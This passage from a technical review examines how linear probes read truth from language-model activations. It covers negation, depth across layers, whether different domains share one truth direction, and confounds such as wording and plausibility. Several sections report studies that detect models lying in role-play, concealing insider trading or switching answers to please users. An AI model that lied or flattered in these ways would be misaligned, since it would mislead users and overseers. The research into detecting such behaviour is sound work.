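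The product τ·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P tracks whether the statement would be true without any "not". This resembles the feature Marks and Tegmark had proposed, the close association between a city and its country.

For affirmative statements, p is 1, so the average true statement lies at μ + (t_G + t_P) and the average false one at μ − (t_G + t_P). A difference-in-means probe fitted on these statements therefore points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, p is −1, and the average true statement lies at μ + (t_G − t_P). After centring, the probe gives it the score

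(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the two directions are at right angles. The average false negated statement gets the same score with the opposite sign. If t_P is longer than t_G, true negated statements score below false ones on average. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_G is longer, the probe separates them correctly, but by a smaller margin than it separates affirmative statements.

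Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), so the affirmative probe is (1, 2). This probe gives a true affirmative statement, at (1, 2), a score of 5. It gives a true negated statement, at (1, −2), a score of −3, and a false negated statement, at (−1, 2), a score of 3. A probe along t_G would give every true statement a score of 1 and every false statement a score of −1.

Marks and Tegmark had found that training on both polarities helps, and the equation also shows how much it should help. If a fraction q of the training statements are negated, the difference in means points along t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P, so t_P cancels completely only when half of them are negated. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment, about 3% of the training statements were negated, which would cancel only about 7% of t_P in a difference-in-means probe.

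### How well two directions fit

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions by fitting them on all topics but one and classifying the statements on the remaining topic. The general direction, t_G, was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction, t_P, was accurate for affirmative statements but misclassified nearly every negated one.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. An affirmative probe had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this makes |t_P|² about 2.4 times |t_G|², so the equation predicts a reversal.

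Bürger and colleagues also used PCA to check whether two directions were enough. They first averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each dataset, to remove variation unrelated to truth. The top two components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance and were close to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" and "or" produced no prominent third component.

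Two directions do not capture every difference between the activations for true and false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, probably by using features specific to that topic. Training on statements with "and" also revealed some structure that transferred to statements with "or".

A classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) combines the score along t_G with a separate estimate of whether the statement is negated, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. On new topics, TTPD was 93.9% accurate, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. On statements with "and" or "or", which neither classifier was trained on, TTPD reached 75.1% and logistic regression 70.2%.

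The difference was larger when the model itself produced the falsehoods. In one role-play, the model was an estate agent who needed a sale and knew that the house had termites. TTPD classified 95% of the clear lies and clearly honest replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The test included only 49 lies and 55 honest replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) later used the method on copies of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on documents that described AI users as helpful, exploitative or otherwise motivated. A truth direction fitted on the original model scored the claims in each copy's own training documents as more true than the competing claims, and this result was robust to negation.

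### Negation across the layers

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured the share of truth-related variance along t_G and along t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to |t_G|² and |t_P|², so they can be substituted directly into the derivation.

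At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. An affirmative probe should then score true affirmative statements in proportion to 0.1 + 0.38 = 0.48 and true negated ones in proportion to 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28. The gap between true and false statements should therefore be 58% as wide for negated statements as for affirmative ones, and reversed, with false statements scoring higher. Simple city statements separate so cleanly that even this narrower gap could leave almost no overlap, which would explain why the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10.

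At layer 12, each share was about 0.33, so the predicted gap is zero. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant as t_P weakened, and probes trained on affirmative city statements began to work on negated ones. The match is only approximate because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which can find a direction different from the difference in means.

They conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions, since Bürger and colleagues had looked at layer 12, in the middle of the transition. The early layers may represent whether the city and country match, and later layers may combine this with the "not". This is more likely than their explanation that the early probes capture polarity, because polarity alone could not separate true from false affirmative statements, which these probes did almost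 perfectly.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) supports this order of events. When Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", attention first carries information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of the combined phrase, "not an amphibian", to the end of the prompt, where it raises the probability of words like "mammal".

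A model can complete these steps and still answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right word above the wrong one in only 50.5% of the negated prompts. Its later layers had been promoting words associated with the negated term, and accuracy rose to 67.8% when Zhou and colleagues blocked those layers' attention to most earlier tokens. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that several base models, trained only to predict text, judged negated statements poorly even though probes could classify the statements as true or false almost perfectly. Further training as assistants corrected the models' answers.

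### Depth or capability?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the failures occur because weaker models have no consistent truth direction, so a better probe would not help. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

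The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the stronger models, the choice of probe made little difference. To check that probes do not create a truth direction by themselves, Bao and colleagues tested them on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC on affirmative statements was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

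However, they tested only one layer per model. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. There, the average AUROC should be near 0.5, and small differences between topics would determine which topics count as successes. Four successes out of six are consistent with this, and the same model might have succeeded on every topic if tested a few layers later.

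Layer depth alone does not explain all the failures, though. Levinstein and Herrmann found reversed rankings in the last layers of LLaMA 30B, where a newer model would probably have resolved the negation. Bao and colleagues' larger models also did better at roughly the same relative depth. Perhaps more capable models combine "not" with the rest of the sentence in earlier layers, and the weakest never do so reliably. Testing this would require applying Poulis and colleagues' layer-by-layer method to Bao and colleagues' range of models.

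The two groups' results agree more closely on statements joined by "and". In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes for single statements transferred to statements with "and" and "or" on every topic, although "or" was harder on three. Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer from single statements about cities to pairs joined by "and".

### Statements that require computation

Truth probes fail to transfer when the model has to do more than combine two facts. Poulis and colleagues wrote nine sets of statements, in three groups of increasing difficulty. Some of the statements are equations, and the false ones are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate is not enough to reject them.

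| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| F1: negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| F2: two facts | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| F3: counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
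| F4: counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Munich, Athens, Dortmund, Paris, Beijing. | Late layers |
| F5: two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Berlin, Athens, Boston, Munich, Paris, Beijing. | Late layers |
| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers |

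The delay is probably because the model has to compute a result before it can represent whether the statement matches it. To judge "37 + 15 = 52", it must first compute the sum, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. Other research also places arithmetic in the middle to late layers. For F4, the model needs five facts about cities, a count and a comparison. The model can solve F3 by checking two facts, as in F2, even though F3 looks like counting, and F3's truth becomes readable as early as F2's.

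When statements required counting, probes could read their truth only at later layers and less reliably. At layer 25, a probe trained on these statements (F4) had an AUROC of 0.82 on new F4 statements, whereas probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, most of the drop occurred between two and three cities, and adding a fourth or fifth made little further difference. This suggests that the difficulty comes from counting itself rather than from the length of the list.

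A probe trained on F3 reached only 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the F4 statements were true, but mostly along a different direction. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on equations with one operation worked well on new equations of that kind but much worse on equations with two operations, and probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

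These results show where a single linear direction fails, but they don't explain why. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge the harder statements correctly. If a model cannot count the cities, it has no correct judgment to represent. The harder statements are also longer, and the model may store the relevant information at an earlier token or in a non-linear form.

Difficulty may also limit how well probes transfer to ordinary questions. Bao and colleagues applied probes trained on simple statements to exam and trivia questions. The probes did better than chance but worse than on most logical variations. They still helped filter out wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of its trivia questions correctly, and among the 80% of answers that the probe accepted, 64.1% were correct. Poulis and colleagues suggest that transfer is weaker because such questions are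 more complex, though the questions also differ from the simple statements in subject and wording.

### Asking the model to judge

In the experiments described above, Poulis and colleagues gave the model bare statements. They also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the final colon. For simple factual statements, this gave a truth direction almost at right angles to the one from bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements became much less accurate at some layers on the new prompts. For arithmetic and counting, the two directions were more alike in the last layers.

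The instruction to judge correctness also improved some kinds of transfer. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred poorly to F0, F1 and F2 when the statements stood alone. With the instruction, their average AUROC on these tasks was 0.96. Probes trained on one operation improved from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts. It did not make probes for simple facts work well on the harder counting tasks in any model.

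The extra words alone do not explain the change. With the meaningless prefix "Green table running bright", truth became readable at about the same layers as in bare statements. The prefix "Read the following sentence" shifted the direction but did not improve transfer as much as asking for a judgement. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference in the layers where truth was readable.

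One possible explanation is that the two probes detect different things. At the end of a bare statement, the model is about to start another sentence, whereas after "Answer:" it is about to output a verdict. The direction found after "Answer:" may therefore partly represent the coming "yes" or "no", which would be the same for an equation as for a fact about a city. This would also explain why differently worded requests for a judgement produced closely aligned directions. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the probe's output matches the truth or the model's answer on statements the model judges incorrectly.

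## Do all kinds of truth share one direction?

One direction can separate true from false statements about cities, whether affirmative or negated, but these are all plain factual claims. "Peter Pan can fly" is true only within a story, and a false statement may be a mistake, a piece of fiction or an attempt to please the user. Researchers disagree about whether models represent truth along the same direction in all these cases. If they do, one probe could detect many kinds of falsehood.

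### Evidence on both sides

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, argue for a universal direction. They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A second probe, trained on more than 40 datasets, was about 70% accurate on kinds of task that were not in its training data. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since about ten examples from each dataset were enough.

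By contrast, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) conclude in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that models have many "skill-specific" representations of truth. They trained probes on ten datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on reached an AUROC of 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for mathematics. Most probes also scored above 0.5 on other datasets, but they rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. Even these transfer scores are generous, because they count a reversed ranking as a success. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning, which is why the researchers call the representations skill-specific.

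In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) also trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets, and compared the probes' directions as well as their accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two datasets. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks did not help.

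They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 coordinates in each activation, and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. This adds little to the case, because no single coordinate of the residual stream is special, and training may select arbitrarily among several that carry the same information.

Orgad's and Azizian's groups both studied the correctness of answers, not the truth of statements. Mathematics problems and trivia questions may be hard for largely different reasons, so probes that detect difficulty could point in different directions even if the truth of statements has a single shared direction.

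### Removing clues in the answer

Correctness probes may also fail to transfer because they rely on clues, such as answer length, that predict correctness in only one dataset. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tries to remove these clues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers. The probe then predicts whether that word is right. The same answer gets opposite labels depending on the word, so its length alone predicts nothing. The added word alone predicts nothing either, because the training data contain equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

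Small neural networks trained this way on TriviaQA were tested on two other question sets, in three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which covers obscure people and things. They beat conventional correctness probes in five of six comparisons, but the conventional probes also used a different token, so the new labels may not explain the whole improvement.

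The networks also beat linear probes in five of six comparisons, but this does not show that correctness is represented non-linearly. A network could use an answer's length to predict whether it is correct, then reverse the prediction when the added word is "False". A weighted sum cannot combine the two clues this way, so the linear results are safer evidence. The difference in means with the covariance correction reached 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA.

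Transfer to obscure subjects also seems to need many dimensions. In Gemma-2-2b, a network restricted to the 16 leading directions of the training data kept about three-quarters of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but did not detectably beat chance on PopQA. It needed about 256 directions to match the unrestricted network on PopQA.

All three datasets contain factual questions, and Orgad's and Azizian's groups had also found transfer between factual tasks. The new labels strengthen that result but don't show that the same direction works for mathematics.

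### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

To reconcile the two sides, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has some truth directions that work in almost all domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. They tested this on five kinds of true and false statements and two kinds of lying.

| Domain | True or honest | False or dishonest |
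|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong. |
| Sycophantic lying | The user agrees with the model's original answer, and the model keeps it. | The user prefers another answer, and the model switches to it. |
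| Expectation-inverted lying | Told to play a dishonest person, the model makes a false statement. | Told to play a dishonest person, the model makes a true statement. |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, about 1,200 of each kind, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. For the sycophantic cases, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and gave an answer. They also included three earlier tests in which models lie to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading.

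The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

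The expectation-inverted cases label true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth would rank them backwards and have an AUROC near 0. An AUROC of about 0.55 means the instruction to play a dishonest person removed most of the separation along this direction. The jointly trained probe must score true statements high in ordinary prompts and low after that instruction, so it tracks something closer to honesty, as the researchers define it, than to truth.

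It is also debatable whether the sycophantic answers are lies. A model might reasonably revise its answer when someone with a PhD in the subject disagrees. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident at first. This pattern could reflect either a real change of assessment or an attempt to please.

### What transfer and joint training can show

Ying and colleagues point out that a shared direction may exist even if probes trained on one domain don't find it. For example, probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even though the two share a truth direction, and the same could happen with any two domains.

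Suppose that in one domain true statements lie at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3), while in another true statements lie at (1, −3) and false ones at (−1, 3). A difference-in-means probe trained on either domain misclassifies every statement in the other. Yet the direction (1, 0) separates true from false in both, and training on the two domains together would find it.

Joint training can also succeed when the model has no shared representation of truth. Suppose the model represents truth along a different axis in each of three domains, and activations in each domain don't vary along the other two axes. A probe along (1, 1, 0) works perfectly in the first two domains and is useless in the third. Adding the third domain to the training data gives (1, 1, 1), which separates true from false in all three. The probe is general in that sense, but it only adds up three unrelated representations.

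This is why similar results have led to opposite conclusions. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did nearly as well as the separate probes. Adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about equally well, which they take as evidence that the directions are orthogonal. But probes that all pointed the same way would also add up to a working probe, so this result is consistent with both orthogonal directions and a single shared one.

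A better test is to leave one domain out of a probe's training data and then try the probe on that domain. Liu and colleagues' probe had modest success on new kinds of task, while Azizian and colleagues' probes did poorly. The strongest evidence for a shared direction is that Ying and colleagues' probes trained on one kind of statement worked on the other four. But this transfer holds only for fairly simple statements. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts about cities failed on counting tasks about the same cities, so transfer depends on the amount of computation a task requires as well as the kind of truth.

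### Comparing directions where the data vary

Ordinary cosine similarity can make two probes look more different than they are in practice. It gives every dimension equal weight, but activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A probe's weight along those low-variance directions has almost no effect on how it ranks statements. Ying and colleagues' data had an effective dimensionality below 200, in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

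*Mahalanobis cosine similarity* takes this into account. For two probes with weights a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together. If the activations vary equally in every direction, this is the same as the ordinary cosine.

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. If the test data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. On these data, the two probes rank statements almost identically.

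The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because aᵀΣb is the covariance of the scores and the square roots are their standard deviations. The correlation therefore depends on the data. In the earlier two-domain example, the same two probes have a correlation of −1 on the second domain's statements.

In experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, it explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer, which means the cosine explained about 35% of the variation. Ying and colleagues attribute this weak relationship to the use of the ordinary cosine.

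The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well. The measure also cannot predict transfer to a domain without labels, because it requires a probe trained on that domain. It is useful because it shows that low ordinary cosines, such as those Azizian and colleagues report, are weak evidence that two probes detect different things.

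### Erasing directions one at a time

Training a probe finds one direction that works, but there may be others. To find more, Ying and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection*. They train a probe, scale its direction v to length 1, and remove it from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

They then train a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe cannot use the direction they removed, so repeating the procedure gives a series of directions at right angles to one another.

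With all domains combined, each of the first five directions worked well across them. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. So there is no single "truth direction", even among general directions.

Next, they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the directions they found at this stage were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. These domain-specific directions had been hard to notice because ordinary probes could rely on the shared ones.

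To find directions of intermediate generality, they used LEACE, which removes all the information about a label that a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. After they erased the information about one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly in their own domains, but transferred to only some other domains. In a simplified mathematical model of these results, the directions that contributed most were shared by three to six domains.

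These experiments support the idea of a spectrum, at least for what a linear probe can detect. They don't show whether the model uses these directions.

### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed

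log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. When the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively. Steering had little effect when the model favoured the wrong answer, so it mostly changed the model's confidence and did not correct its mistakes.

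The effects are small, since a change of 0.05 makes the correct answer only about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The comparison also favours the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements like those in the test. The general direction mixed facts with sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific directions, with only the specific ones affecting the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

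### Cones of directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, also look for several directions, but within simple facts about cities, animals and chemical elements. They choose directions by their effect on the model's answers instead of training a classifier. The model has to answer "Yes" or "No" to each statement, and they search for a vector v that minimises

L = λ₁·L_add + λ₂·L_ablate + λ₃·L_retain.

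The first term is small if adding v makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements. The second is small if removing v makes it answer "No" to true ones. The third is small if the intervention doesn't change the model's responses to unrelated instructions. The λs weight the three terms.

Yu and colleagues look for up to five such vectors, all at right angles. Together they define a *concept cone*, the set of all combinations

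λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ,

where every coefficient is zero or positive, and at least one is positive. (These λs are unrelated to those in the loss.) In two dimensions, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1). Negative coefficients are excluded because they would reverse a vector's effect.

If the whole cone represents truth, any direction inside it should change the model's answers. Yu and colleagues tested 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often the model's correct answers became wrong.

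| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Even five-dimensional cones nearly always worked in the three larger models. In the smaller ones, adding dimensions often made the intervention less reliable, perhaps because the extra vectors captured unrelated features.

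These vectors may control the answer rather than the model's assessment of truth. Every true statement in the experiment has the answer "Yes" and every false one "No", so a direction that only makes "Yes" more likely would satisfy both steering terms. The directions also worked best at 60% to 75% of the model's depth, where it may already be computing its reply. Asking questions such as "Is this statement false?" would separate the two possibilities, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

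### How much one axis captures

Vicidomini (July 2026) asks how much information about truth is lost by using a single axis. The study covers 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis is the main direction of the differences in activations within each pair. The study compares it with a logistic regression probe that can use the whole activation.

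In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, and the full probe had 0.989. On CounterFact, a collection of more obscure facts, the model completed only 32% of the statements correctly, and the AUROC fell to 0.792 for the axis and 0.854 for the full probe. The single axis therefore separated true from false statements less well when the model knew fewer of the facts, but the full probe declined almost as much, and the gap between them grew only from 0.051 to 0.062.

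Vicidomini goes further and claims that the gap itself depends on knowledge, so that truth needs more dimensions when the model knows less. The evidence for this is weak. The increase from 0.051 to 0.062 is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.022 that the study gives for a single AUROC on 250 pairs. Comparisons within model families are also mixed:

| Models compared | Facts known | Gap |
|---|---|---|
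| Llama-3.2, 1B and 3B | 36% and 42% | 0.141 and 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base and instruction-tuned | 36% and 34% | 0.098 and 0.007 |
| Granite, 1B and 3B | 26% and 34% | 0.144 and 0.150 |

Only the Llama models follow the claimed pattern. In the Gemma models, the version that knew slightly fewer facts had a much smaller gap, and in the Granite models the gap grew slightly as knowledge increased.

Mixing different material had a much clearer effect. When Vicidomini combined CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the full probe scored 0.841 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and the single axis scored 0.638, so the gap between them rose to 0.203. This suggests that truth lies along somewhat different directions in the two datasets.

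Even among the ordinary facts in CounterFact, truth directions seem to be related but not identical. Vicidomini fitted separate axes for 33 types of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and recorded which axes were close together in each model. The pattern was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.798 after a correction for measurement noise. It was absent before the first layer, so it comes from the models' processing and not just from the words.

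### How post-training separates sycophancy

*Post-training* turns a base model into a chat model that follows instructions and answers questions. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions to find out when sycophantic answers become so different from other falsehoods.

Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59. The directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of falsehood were also less similar after post-training. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only with stronger regularisation, which penalises large probe weights.

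Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence so far is only correlational, because post-training changes many things at once. A direct test would be to move the activations for sycophantic answers back towards their arrangement in the base model and check whether the chat model gives in to users less often.

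## Does the probe read truth, or something that goes along with it?

If another property correlates with truth in the training data, a probe may track that property instead, and a high score on similar statements won't show which one it tracks. The main alternatives are the wording of the statements, how plausible they sound, the answer the model is about to give, and the answer the situation calls for. Researchers separate each of these from truth by looking for cases where the two differ, or by measuring how well the property predicts the labels on its own.

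### Wording

The words of a statement may give its label away. To measure this, Garg trained classifiers that had no access to a model's activations. They saw only which short fragments each statement contained, such as single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters. Garg calls the accuracy of the best such classifier the *floor*, and only a probe score above it is evidence that the model has added something. With a ceiling of 1, the share of the available improvement that a probe achieves is

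(probe − floor) / (1 − floor).

A classifier trained and tested on the same dataset was close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but on the number comparisons it reached 99% accuracy for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than". A weighted sum of fragments can approximate the comparison, for example by adding more for "ninety" than for "sixty" at the start of the sentence and subtracting more for "ninety" at the end. A probe that succeeds on the number statements it was trained on is therefore weak evidence of a truth direction.

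Transfer between datasets is a better test, because wording learned in one dataset may be useless in another. Garg compared the text-only classifiers with Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probes for two Llama-2 models:

| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
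| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes achieve at least 92% of the available improvement, so wording cannot explain the transfer. In the last two rows, the text-only classifiers do worse than chance because the patterns they learned predict the wrong labels. The negated city statements repeat the same pairs of cities and countries with the labels reversed, and a large first number makes "larger than" true but "smaller than" false.

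The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 on "smaller than" and the 70B probe's 0.37 on negated cities are close to these floors. Neither result supports the idea that the probes had found truth. The results also don't prove that the probes rely on wording, since a model's representation of which number is larger would produce the same reversal.

A better classifier might raise the floor, but even these simple text-only classifiers cast doubt on some other well-known probes. Published probes that infer a chat user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, while the text-only classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.98.

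Wording is a bigger problem when the model writes the text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small Qwen3 models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.818, while a baseline using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, had an AUROC of 0.947. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot the errors from the text alone.

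A probe can also predict whether an answer is correct from how hard the question is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with baselines that used only the prompt. The probes were 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting which answers were correct, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions alone. Both differences were within the noise.

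### Plausibility

Garg's classifiers cannot measure how plausible a statement sounds, but a language model can. A probe could therefore outperform them by tracking plausibility rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark's control with "likely" text rules out the possibility that the probe tracks only next-token probability. But a statement can also sound plausible for other reasons, such as many people believing it.

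*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe trained to separate falsehoods that people in a past era believed from falsehoods that they did not. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe was not simply measuring whether a claim was once widely believed. It might still track some other kind of plausibility.

Logic problems allow a more direct test, because whether a conclusion follows depends on the premises. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. A probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.962. When the researchers removed the premises and trained a new probe, it still reached 0.817, so a probe could achieve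 about two-thirds of the original's above-chance performance from the conclusion alone.

The result depended on the type of change. Negating a conclusion often makes it sound odd, and the probe scored 0.933 on negations without the premises. Swapping the roles in a sentence makes a different claim with the same words, and on these swaps the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The sample contained only 46 role swaps, but the large gap suggests that the model compared the conclusion with the premises.

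Villuri and colleagues also designed a task in which plausibility could not help. The model was given a series of moves by an ant on a grid, followed by a claim such as "the ant is at (−3, 2)". Every false position was the correct endpoint of some other path, and a probe given only the claim had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. With the moves included, the AUROC was 0.70 for paths of two or three steps and 0.58 for longer ones. These scores are much lower probably because the model had difficulty tracking the ant, as its own output predicted the right answer no better than the probe did.

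#### Truth and plausibility during training

When true statements also sound true, a model faces the same ambiguity as a probe. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, studied which of the two properties models pick up from examples. They showed each model a list of obvious claims labelled "True" or "False", such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they tested it on claims where truth and plausibility disagree:

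- 287 surprising truths, such as "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper".
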